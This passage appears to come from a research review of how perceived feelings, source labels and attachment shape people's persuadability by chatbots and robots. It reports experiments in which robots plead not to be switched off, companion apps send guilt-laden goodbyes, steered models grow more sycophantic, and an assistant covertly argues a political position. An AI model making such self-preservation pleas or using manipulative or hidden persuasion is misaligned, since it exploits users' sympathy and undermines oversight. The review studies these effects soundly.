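Whether people could reply explains why Tomaino found an effect and Gallegos and colleagues did not, but it doesn't explain the results of the two experiments on conspiracy theories, where people could also reply. Before the conversation, Ballot and colleagues asked participants to write down the evidence for their belief, and Boissin and colleagues asked participants to explain theirs. The label may have had less effect because participants had already thought of many of the reasons that, on Tomaino's theory, arguing with a human would have brought to mind.

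A label may also matter little when the factual arguments are strong. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that fact-based messages tend to persuade people regardless of who wrote them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, likewise attribute AI's advantage to how much information it can quickly supply. Whether to exercise in the morning is more a matter of taste, so participants may pay more attention to who is speaking. Esther Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the source could still matter in other settings.

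Perceived bias fits the results better than whether the source is a human or a machine. Lu and her colleagues found that people were more open to AI when they thought it was less biased than a human. Ballot and colleagues found that the human was more persuasive and also seemed more neutral. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people rated the American and Chinese chatbots as about equally objective and found them equally persuasive.

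An experiment on political bias supports this interpretation, because it randomly varied what people were told about the machine. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that warning people that a model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. People who received the strongest warning also rated the model as less persuasive (d = −0.31). People can therefore resist a machine because it seems to be on the other side, even if it doesn't seem human or appear to have feelings.

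This could also explain why the AI label's effect varies. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences and bad publicity have made people more suspicious of language models since the earlier studies. If so, people who once associated the label with a neutral machine may now associate it with an unreliable or manipulative one.

### What a human label can say about feelings

A human label changes several beliefs about the source at once, and perceived feeling is only one of them. In a simple model, the difference that a label makes to persuasion is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its effect:

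difference = b₁ × Δfeeling + b₂ × Δneutrality + b₃ × Δexpertise + b₄ × Δpersuadability + …

Each Δ is how much the human label changes one belief about the source, and each b is the effect of that belief on persuasion when the others stay the same. A source-label experiment measures only the total. Ballot and colleagues also estimate the neutrality term at 3.8 points, because perceived neutrality rises by 0.68 points and each of those points adds 5.65 points of persuasion. That leaves about 2 points for everything else, including feelings.

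The null results still put some limit on how large the effect of feelings could be. If seeing feelings in a source made people much harder to persuade, a human expert should have been much less persuasive than an expert AI, unless other beliefs about the human made up for it. Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference. It is possible that other beliefs cancelled the effect almost exactly in one experiment, but this is less likely across several experiments with different topics and labels.

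But this limit applies to feelings that people take for granted. A reader who learns that a policy expert wrote a message does not think about whether the expert can suffer. A chatbot that seems to have feelings is unusual, so the user may keep thinking about its feelings throughout the conversation. Believing that the source has feelings could therefore have a larger effect when the source is a machine.

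There is a little evidence on whether seeing a mind in an AI system affects persuasion when people know it is an AI. Ballot and colleagues asked the AI-label group whether the chatbot had acted intentionally and could have chosen to respond differently. The answers had almost no correlation with belief change (0.02 among 185 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.16), so people who saw intentions in the chatbot were apparently neither much easier nor much harder to persuade. However, the questions were about choice and intention, which a user could see in a chatbot without thinking that it feels anything.

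An AI that people believe has feelings would not simply fall halfway between a machine and a human. People might see it as sincere but unable to change its mind, like a person with a fixed conviction. They might also infer that it has aims of its own, as readers did when Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as sentient. Whether this made them resist would probably depend on the topic. A chatbot that seems to fear being switched off has an obvious interest in a debate about AI rights, but none in a debate about whether people should exercise in the morning. If perceived feelings cause resistance by suggesting a motive, they should do so mainly in the debate about AI rights.

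Seeing feelings in an AI system could also make people argue less. Dawkins kept his doubts about Claudia's consciousness to himself to spare its feelings, whereas Tomaino's participants kept quiet because they saw no point in arguing. If Tomaino is right that voicing objections strengthens them, people who stay quiet out of consideration could become easier to persuade, just like those who see no point in arguing.

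## Sympathy: do people comply when a machine appears to suffer?

When Dawkins kept quiet to spare Claudia's feelings, he did something for the chatbot without changing his mind. Sympathy can lead other people to do the same. If a system can suffer, its request to stay switched on becomes a moral claim, and someone can grant it without trusting the system's factual claims or learning anything new about the topic.

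It may not take much perceived sentience either. Let p be the probability, in someone's view, that a system can suffer. Let h be what they would give up to spare it that suffering if they were certain, and c the cost of doing what it asks. A person who weighs these up will comply when

p × h > c

In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience. At those odds, someone who would pay $20 to prevent distress they were sure was real should pay up to $1. Leaving a machine on for a few more minutes takes almost no effort, so even a small chance that it can suffer could be reason enough to do it. Few people calculate like this, and an impression of suffering may lead them to comply anyway.

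Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient slightly raised moral consideration, but agreeing on a questionnaire that AI deserves fair treatment requires no sacrifice. Experiments with robots show what people do when a machine makes a request.

### Robots that ask to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. According to the instructions, participants would then have to switch the robot off, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When they went to do so, the robot begged them to leave it on. They switched it off with a dial, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An experimenter in another room controlled everything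 the robot did.

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. On average, they took 34.5 seconds if it had given good advice and politely asked whether it could make a suggestion, and 11.8 seconds if it had given bad advice and insisted that it was its turn. Bartneck and colleagues reasoned that people would not hesitate to switch off something they saw as lifeless, and concluded that an intelligent, agreeable robot seems more alive.

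This reasoning is circular, since the hesitation is the only evidence that anyone saw the robot as alive. Participants were asked how intelligent the robot was, but not whether it could feel. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment cannot show that begging made a difference. The clock ran from the instruction until the dial reached "off", so some of the measured time may just have been spent listening. Only eight people met the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be between 15 and 54 seconds. Enjoyment of the game is unlikely to explain the hesitation, though, because participants liked playing with the less intelligent robot more.

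*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) provides the missing comparison. In the study, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice on a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half the participants, Nao cried out "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. With the others, it stayed silent.

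Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 43. Because people were randomly assigned to hear the plea or not, this is good evidence that a machine's plea on its own behalf can change what people do.

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left Nao on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. One woman wrote, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". Three said they had a free choice, two wondered if the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. So nearly one in five of those who heard the plea left the robot on and mentioned pity. But people often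 explain their actions afterwards with whatever reason sounds sensible, and pity is an obvious one to give after a robot has said it is scared.

### Did they think the robot could feel?

Horstmann and colleagues gave participants the Godspeed scales for animacy (how alive a robot seems), anthropomorphism and likeability, but analyzed only likeability. They published the full data set, so other researchers could check whether the people who left Nao on also saw it as more alive. But the animacy scale would be a rough measure of perceived feelings, since a robot can seem lively without seeming able to suffer.

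The experiment included another test of whether perceived feelings matter. Before the plea, Nao had been chatty with half the participants. It told jokes, talked about its likes and dislikes, and said it was looking forward to cake and presents on its birthday. With the other half, it only confirmed their answers and announced the next task. The style of conversation had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on, with or without the plea. If people comply because they see a robot as a feeling being, the plea should have worked better for the chatty robot.

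The people who did switch Nao off showed a stranger pattern.

| Average time before trying to switch Nao off | After a plea | Without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty robot | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Task-focused robot | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

People hesitated longest when the plea came from the robot that had shown no feelings before. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst surprised people because it clashed with their impression of the robot, and that they needed time to make sense of it. Curiosity could also have contributed, since people with a strong interest in technology hesitated longer after a plea than without one, while those with little interest did not.

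Times in the slowest group varied widely, so a few very hesitant people may account for much of the average. The table also excludes everyone who left the robot on, and they may have been the most sympathetic. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating hesitation as a measure of sympathy, as Bartneck and colleagues did.

Liking the robot did not explain compliance either. Participants liked the chatty Nao more. Those who liked the robot more felt more stressed after deciding whether to switch it off, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on.

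The plea combined a request with an expression of fear. Horstmann and colleagues compared it only with silence, so some people may have complied simply out of politeness, which Nass's participants showed even to computers that displayed no feelings. A robot that calmly asked to be left on because it was still saving data would have made the same request without appearing to suffer.

### What the experimenter seemed to want

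Participants in Horstmann and colleagues' study were also unsure what the experimenter wanted. On a scale from 1 (the loudspeaker announcement was a request) to 5 (it offered a free choice), their answers averaged 2.9 and varied widely. This uncertainty cannot explain the result alone, because participants with a silent robot heard the same announcement and nearly all of them switched the robot off. But it may have made the plea more effective. The cover story was that the study was testing a new algorithm to improve the robot's interaction with people, so participants could reasonably have thought that responding to the plea was part of the test.

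*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) removed most of that uncertainty. The experimenter told 106 participants at the start to switch the robot off when they had finished working with it, but at the end the robot asked them not to. A third left it on, about the same share as in the German experiment, even though this meant disobeying the experimenter.

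People with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to comply, as were those who said the request made them tense and uncomfortable. This discomfort could mean that they felt sorry for the robot, but also that they found it awkward to refuse or disliked having to choose between two conflicting instructions. Participants who had been in charge of the robot took less time to refuse its request and more time to accept it. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that being in charge makes it easier to see a robot as just a robot. But managers also turn down requests from human subordinates, so being in charge may make it easier to refuse even someone who clearly has feelings.

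All 106 participants received the request, so the study cannot show how many would have left a silent robot on. It is also circular in the same way as the earlier work, since Őrsi and colleagues chose the switch-off task because they thought it captured anthropomorphism in people's behaviour.

They also describe a 2019 experiment by Spatola that comes closer to measuring the relevant belief. A human told people to switch off a robot while the robot protested. People who thought that the mind is separate from the body were more likely to switch it off. They probably doubted that hardware could ever be conscious, so this is what the sympathy hypothesis predicts. But they also had more negative attitudes towards robots in general, so they may simply have cared less about a robot's protests. Also, someone can believe that a machine could have a mind without believing that this particular robot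 is frightened.

### When someone else gives the orders

In a 2014 experiment by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, participants ordered a humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, one of which the robot had built. People were less likely to make the robot finish when it protested and showed distress. As in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, the robot both refused and displayed emotion, so either could have caused the effect.

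In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz then asked whether such protests work only because people hear a voice. They found evidence that a protest has to use words but does not have to be spoken aloud. Earlier work had suggested that a robot's appearance makes little difference to how people receive its protest. Both results matter for chatbots, which use words but usually have no body and often no voice.

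People don't always give in to a machine that appears to suffer, especially when a human insists. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter urged participants to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version by Bartneck and others that replaced the man with a robot. Every participant went up to the highest voltage, although they showed compassion for the robot and felt uncomfortable. In the corresponding human version, 40% went that far. In another study, every participant followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Most giggled or laughed while they did it, possibly to release tension.

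These results seem to conflict with those of Őrsi and colleagues, in which a third of participants sided with the robot. The amount of pressure probably matters, since it takes more resolve to stop while an experimenter is urging you on than to leave a switch alone. Sympathy for a machine may be strong enough to stop people from doing something optional, but too weak to make many of them defy an authority.

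Robots can also get people to comply without appearing to suffer. In an experiment at the University of Manitoba, described in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), participants had to rename files for 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they wanted. If they tried to stop, the experimenter responded with increasingly firm prompts, from "Please Continue. We need more data." to "The experiment requires that you continue." For half the participants the experimenter was a man in a lab coat, and for the others it was a 58-centimetre Nao robot with a childlike voice. 86% of participants stayed to the end with the man, compared with 46% with the robot.

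Some participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises. A few said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken but had carried on anyway. Renaming files for 80 minutes takes much more effort than leaving a robot switched on, yet people complied with the robot's orders at least as often as with Nao's expressions of fear. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, and some people might have stayed for 80 minutes without any prompts. But the result shows that people can comply with a robot's request without feeling sympathy for it.

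Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, extended this work to a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept going under a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggest that its perceived authority matters more. Perceived authority is also another possible explanation for the results of the switch-off experiments. A robot in a university laboratory has some of the authority of the researchers who put it there, so some participants may have treated its plea as an instruction from the researchers.

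However, authority does not always make a robot more persuasive. In 2021, Saunderson and Nejat had the humanoid robot Pepper offer suggestions while people did memory and attention tasks. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the robot ran the experiment for half of the 32 participants and assisted a human experimenter for the other half. The second group accepted more of the robot's help. Offers of rewards also influenced participants more than threats of penalties. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that a robot in charge may seem illegitimate or domineering, or may threaten people's sense of autonomy. A robot that pleads does not claim authority, which could help it avoid the resistance that orders provoke.

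### Emotional appeals about other things

Robots can use emotional language to influence people on questions unrelated to the robot's welfare. University of Toronto Engineering describes an experiment in which two robots competed to influence 200 people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. Of the strategies the researchers tried, an emotional one and a logical one worked best. In another version of the game, the emotional strategy worked better than both the logical one and a neutral control.

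A robot's emotional appeal gives people no evidence about how many jelly beans are in a jar, but it can give them other reasons to side with the robot, for instance to be nice to it. Changing a guess is also an easy favour, because being wrong does little harm. Someone who does so to please the robot has complied with it, but may not have changed their mind about the number of jelly beans. To distinguish compliance from a change of mind, a researcher could ask for a second estimate that the robot will never see and pay people for accuracy.

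The same problem would arise if a chatbot wrote that it would be sad if the user disagreed with it about immigration. Users who report their opinions in the chat window may claim to agree to spare the chatbot's feelings, much as Nass's participants were polite when they used a computer to rate that same computer. An experimenter could mistake this politeness for a change of belief.

### Chatbots that ask for donations

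Donations are a more concrete measure, because people have to give up money. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 76 students who talked to a chatbot on a mock-up of an animal rescue charity's website. The students knew they would enter a raffle for $10, and the chatbot asked how much of the $10 they would give to the charity. For some students, the chatbot was called Benji, had a picture of a robot, and wrote that it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. For others, it had no name, picture or history. The chatbot then either gave statistics about homeless animals or told a story about rescuers who had to amputate a cat's infected leg.

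Benji did not raise more money than the nameless chatbot (p = 0.70). But 82% of students offered the full $10, and the average was $8.66, so donations could rise by only $1.34. With two equal groups, that was about the smallest difference the study could detect. The prize was also hypothetical for most participants, who were pledging money they had not yet won. We can learn little from this experiment about whether making a chatbot more human-like increases donations.

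The study provides even weaker evidence about perceived sentience. Benji's name and history did not make students consciously see the chatbot as more human-like. Novozhilova and colleagues report that these details did increase "mindless" anthropomorphism, measured with ratings such as how friendly and likeable the chatbot was, but the difference was not significant when the statistics and story versions were considered separately. Nobody asked the students whether Benji could feel anything. They also knew about the charity and its animals, so the story could make them feel sorry for the cat without feeling anything for the chatbot.

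Novozhilova and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, people were more willing to donate after talking to a chatbot with a human name, while in another, human-like language made them less willing. In a third, people felt more empathy for a robot when it was given a name and a history. These findings are compatible because people can feel more for the machine that is asking without caring more about the cause.

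Participants gave the most favourable ratings to the nameless chatbot that used statistics. Perhaps a chatbot that talks about its love of animals seems insincere to people who doubt that it can love anything. If so, emotional language could reduce compliance among people who see no feelings in the system and increase it among those who do.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps sell conversation with a simulated friend or partner, and some of their chatbots make emotional appeals on their own behalf. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six of these apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). The chatbots answered roughly two in five with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments with US adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye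 by up to 14 times.

This effect on behaviour is large, but sympathy does not seem to be the main cause. De Freitas and colleagues traced the extra engagement to curiosity and anger. A user who asks what the chatbot was about to reveal is responding to a hint, which would work just as well if the machine felt nothing. A user who writes back to complain also stays longer, but probably not out of sympathy. Engagement is therefore a poor measure of sympathetic compliance unless researchers also look at what people write.

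Chatbot messages come closest to a plea when the chatbot seems hurt or lonely because the user is leaving. These messages may affect a regular user differently from a participant who first used the chatbot fifteen minutes ago, because the regular user has grown attached to it over weeks and has a relationship to protect.

### Pleading for itself and pleading for a cause

The evidence that people comply with machines that appear to suffer is stronger when the machine appeals on its own behalf than when it asks for something else. Horstmann and colleagues found a large difference in a randomised experiment, and Őrsi and colleagues found a similar rate of compliance when complying meant disobeying an instruction. The donation experiment could not have shown much of an effect, and the jelly-bean experiments involved guesses that people had little reason to defend. There is also a theoretical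 reason to expect a difference, since a robot's fear is directly relevant to whether someone should switch it off but not to how many animals need a home.

It is uncertain how far the robot results apply to chatbots. Briggs and colleagues found that protest need not be spoken, which suggests that text could be enough. But closing a chat window differs from switching off a robot, because the conversation is still there the next day. Deleting a companion's memory or retiring a familiar model is closer to what Bartneck and colleagues' participants did when they turned the dial. Pleas may also become less effective as people get used to them. A machine that said it was scared was new to the people who heard Nao, but someone who has used chatbots for years may have seen many such messages.

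The two cases also differ in how much people stood to lose by complying. Participants who left Nao on gave up nothing, so pity, politeness or a faint doubt could have been enough. Lemoine risked his job for LaMDA. By the formula above, a risk that large makes sense only for someone who is fairly sure that the system can suffer, or who cares enormously about the small chance that it can. An experiment in which people had to give up more and more to grant a robot's plea could show how many would still comply.

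## Attachment: what repeated contact changes

Participants had spent about ten minutes with Nao before it asked to stay on. When Lemoine went public in 2022, he had been using LaMDA since the previous year. Over that much time, belief and attachment can strengthen each other, because thinking a chatbot may have feelings gives someone a reason to care about it, and they may then want it to have feelings.

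Suppose that each extra point of belief adds f points of attachment, and each extra point of attachment adds g points of belief. If a cue directly raises belief by d points, then belief eventually rises by

d / (1 − f × g)

as long as f × g is below 1. With f and g both at 0.5, a cue that directly adds 3 points ends up adding 4. The values are invented, but they show why a one-session experiment could underestimate the effect: it would mostly pick up the first 3 points.

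Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied part of this loop in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigning 183 people to text with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. People who began with a stronger wish for company tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who did so reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends, for better or worse. But the study randomised who used Replika, not who saw it as human-like, so people who wanted company more may simply have been more affected by it. The scale also combined 22 items on experience, agency, consciousness and human-likeness, and the study examined social life, not persuasion.

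### Steering a model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, and measured both attachment and beliefs about AI consciousness. They steered Llama-3.1-70B with a vector, like the one that made models claim to be conscious. A multiplier, λ, set how much of the vector they added to the model's activations. The model is cold and formal at λ = −1, unchanged at 0, and warm and personal at 1. The researchers also used −0.5 and 0.5, so they had five versions that differed only in λ.

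To find the vector, they had language models write about 16,000 examples, each with a warm reply and a cold one to the same message. They then measured how much a candidate vector changed the probability of each reply:

preference shift = change in log P(warm reply) − change in log P(cold reply)

Training adjusted the vector until adding it made this shift strongly positive and subtracting it made the shift strongly negative. In a pilot with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while the replies stayed about equally coherent.

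Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but users can undo them. When simulated users said things like "act more like a tool", models given only instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25. This matters over four weeks, because a participant could talk a cold chatbot that relied on instructions into being friendly.

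The vector's strength can be set precisely, but it changes several traits at once. The warm examples combined humour, personal disclosure and interest in the user with simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a wider range of λ than the trial used. A participant with a warm version therefore had a chatbot that seemed to feel more and probably also agreed with them more.

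### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial ran in spring 2025 with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about UK policy. They also varied whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

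The table gives the difference between people with the two warm versions and people with the two cold ones.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
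| Likeable | +5.4 |
| AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

People with a warm version felt closer to it but found it no more helpful. Reliance rose less than every other rating in the table except helpfulness, and the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). These results compare warm versions with cold ones, so making an ordinary chatbot warmer would probably have a smaller effect. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28.

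In the single-session group, warmth raised the belief that AI really is conscious by only 0.9 points, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. Timing could also explain the difference. The four-week group answered the question straight after their last conversation, but the single-session group answered a month after theirs. A single conversation may have raised the belief for a day or two before it faded. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

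If belief and attachment strengthen each other, both should grow over the four weeks. Kirk and colleagues measured beliefs about consciousness only at the end, so they could not track whether those beliefs grew, and their weekly measures of attachment moved in different directions. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, with most of the rise in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer versions. The warm versions' advantage in how engaging people found them also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

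For the average participant, then, the novelty wore off before a self-reinforcing closeness could develop. But 23% of people grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. The warm versions raised this share by about 4 percentage points. The classification uses only the direction of each change, so some of these people may have changed very little.

### The dose-response curve

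A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes as the dose increases. Kirk and colleagues fitted most of theirs with a cubic equation:

rating = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For liking and attachment, b₁ was positive and the other two slopes were negative. When λ is small, λ² and λ³ are much smaller, so a little warmth raises the rating. As λ approaches 1, the negative terms grow faster than the positive one and the rating falls. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5. Only five doses were tested, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

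Kirk and colleagues suggest that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what people expect of a machine. That fits Jang and colleagues' finding that students felt closest to a machine-like counsellor after it had disclosed a little about itself.

The belief that AI really is conscious followed a linear trend instead, so the warmest chatbot seems to have produced the strongest belief but not the strongest attachment. Researchers could use this difference to test which of the two makes people easier to persuade. If attachment does, a chatbot at λ = 0.5 should persuade more than one at λ = 1, but if the belief does, the warmest chatbot should persuade most. The second result would be harder to interpret because sycophancy also rises with λ. An experiment that compared only a cold chatbot with a very warm one could miss the peak in attachment.

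### Saying goodbye

At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. They had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who didn't (65.6 versus 35.9 out of 100), so the choice seems to reflect attachment. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which would mean a rise from roughly 28% to 44%.

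Politeness probably accounts for some of the goodbyes. People with the coldest version also said goodbye quite often, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. They may have hoped for a friendlier reply. But politeness alone would not explain why, after a month but not after a single session, the choice to say goodbye depended on how warm the version was.

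### Reliance and changes of opinion

The reliance score averages responses to two statements. The first is about wanting to talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and the second is "I have used information that the AI told me or acted on its advice". Only the second is about behaviour, and it depends on what people remember and are willing to report. Someone could also score high on it after using the AI to look up a recipe.

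The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional and personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of warmth, and this gap widened from 7.2 to 10.1 points over the four weeks. Personal topics also made AI seem more conscious, by 5.4 points. A survey of ordinary users could therefore find that people who see feelings in a chatbot rely on it more, but only because discussing personal problems with it increases both.

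The trial also tested persuasion more directly. In the policy debates, the chatbot argued in favour of a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after each conversation. About 1,000 people, spread across the five levels of warmth, did this for up to 20 sessions. Kirk and colleagues also gave participants persuasion tasks about moral questions and donations. They left all these results for a separate paper. The published results show that repeated contact with a warm chatbot changes how people feel and what they believe about AI, but not whether it makes them easier to persuade.

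### Following advice in daily life

People can act on advice from a chatbot they have had no time to become attached to. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

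Participants also followed serious advice. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the chatbot suggested, and the rate stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the overall rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers suggest that this information made the advice more feasible and useful, which could happen without users feeling closer to the chatbot.

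These figures are also self-reported. Some people may have said yes to please the researchers, or counted something they had already planned to do. Existing plans cannot explain every case, because people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them, but found no clear difference for the broader measure of sycophancy. The study did not vary how much the chatbot seemed to feel.

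In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot advised 992 people on their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day they rated how close they felt to the chatbot, how competent it was and how willing they were to take its advice. Between the first and last sessions, closeness rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, perceived competence by 0.6 and willingness to take advice by 0.3, where the standard deviation measures how much a person's ratings normally vary from day to day.

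The attachment hypothesis predicts this, but we would expect the same if people had simply learned that the chatbot gave decent advice. The two explanations are hard to separate when closeness and perceived competence rise together. The topic also changed every day, which may have affected how useful the advice seemed.

Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants a behavioural task after the last session. The chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting only plausible ones. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted no more impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot did not. Everyone did the task only once, after five days of contact, so the results cannot show whether the contact had made them less critical.

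### A familiar chatbot with an agenda

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that people already know can gradually change their opinions. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 US voters used for four weeks. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during that time. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version, then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income with a chatbot during the final survey.

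Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. One reason is that four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. But even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A typical conversation with hidden persuasion contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

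Familiarity did not make up for a lack of argument. The effect of the hidden arguments was larger among people who had already trusted the assistant (0.060 against 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The study is a weaker test of attachment, because its assistant helped people plan trips and check facts and did not try to befriend them. It also did not compare a familiar chatbot with an unfamiliar one making the same open argument, so repeated contact could still make a full conversation more persuasive.

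Velez and colleagues also found a possible drawback to using a relationship this way. People who received the hidden arguments were slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Someone attached to a companion might overlook signs of persuasion, or might feel more betrayed if they noticed them.

### People who already use social AI

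In the population-guessing task, people who used AI companions more often took less AI advice, the opposite of what the attachment hypothesis suggests. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how often they used social AI such as Replika or Character AI, on an eight-step scale from never to more than once a day. With each step up, the consciousness rating for ChatGPT was 4.5 points higher and the advice-taking rate was 2.3 percentage points lower. Between the two ends of the scale, that would be a difference of about 31 points in perceived consciousness and 16 percentage points in advice-taking.

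Seeing more consciousness in ChatGPT probably explains only a small part of this difference. Given the weak correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking (−0.10), a rating 4.5 points higher would go with a fall in advice-taking of about 0.6 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the 2.3-point difference. The rest must come mostly from something else about people who use social AI. Frequent users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa took more of ChatGPT's advice, by 3 percentage points per step, but saw no more consciousness in it. They may be more used to asking machines for facts, while people who use social AI may look to it for company.

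Colombatto and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and it depends on a minority of the sample, since more than half had never used social AI. It is also a poor test of attachment because the advice came from ChatGPT, and a bond with Replika gives people no reason to trust ChatGPT on factual questions such as the population of Colombia. The finding is evidence against the idea that companionship makes people more receptive to AI in general. To test whether it makes them more receptive to their own companion, researchers would have to give the advice through that companion, preferably on a topic the user would normally discuss with it.

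## Experimental designs that isolate perceived sentience

No experiment described so far has changed only how much feeling people see in an AI system and then measured how easily it persuades them. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the warm chatbots seemed more conscious than the cold ones, but people also felt closer to the warm chatbots, which probably agreed with them more. To isolate perceived sentience, researchers first need to define precisely the effect they want to estimate.

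### A difference between two differences

The effect is how much a chatbot persuades people when they believe it feels, minus how much it persuades them when they do not. A persuasion effect is already a difference, between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who had a neutral one, so the experiment needs four groups:

effect of perceived sentience = (PH − NH) − (PL − NL)

P and N stand for persuasive and neutral conversations, and H and L for high and low perceived sentience. Each pair of letters is a group's average opinion after the conversation, on a 100-point scale where higher numbers are closer to the chatbot's position. PH − NH is therefore the persuasion effect for people who see feelings in the chatbot, and PL − NL is the effect for people who do not.

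The neutral groups matter because a belief about a chatbot can change opinions without any persuasion. If a chatbot argues for a law against deleting AI companions, believing that it has feelings could raise support for the law even if its arguments persuade no one. With the invented averages below, perceived sentience adds 3 points to the persuasion effect. Without the neutral groups, a researcher would compare 63 with 58 and report an effect of 5 points.

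| | High perceived sentience | Low perceived sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 63 | 58 |
| Neutral conversation | 52 | 50 |
| Persuasion effect | 11 | 8 |

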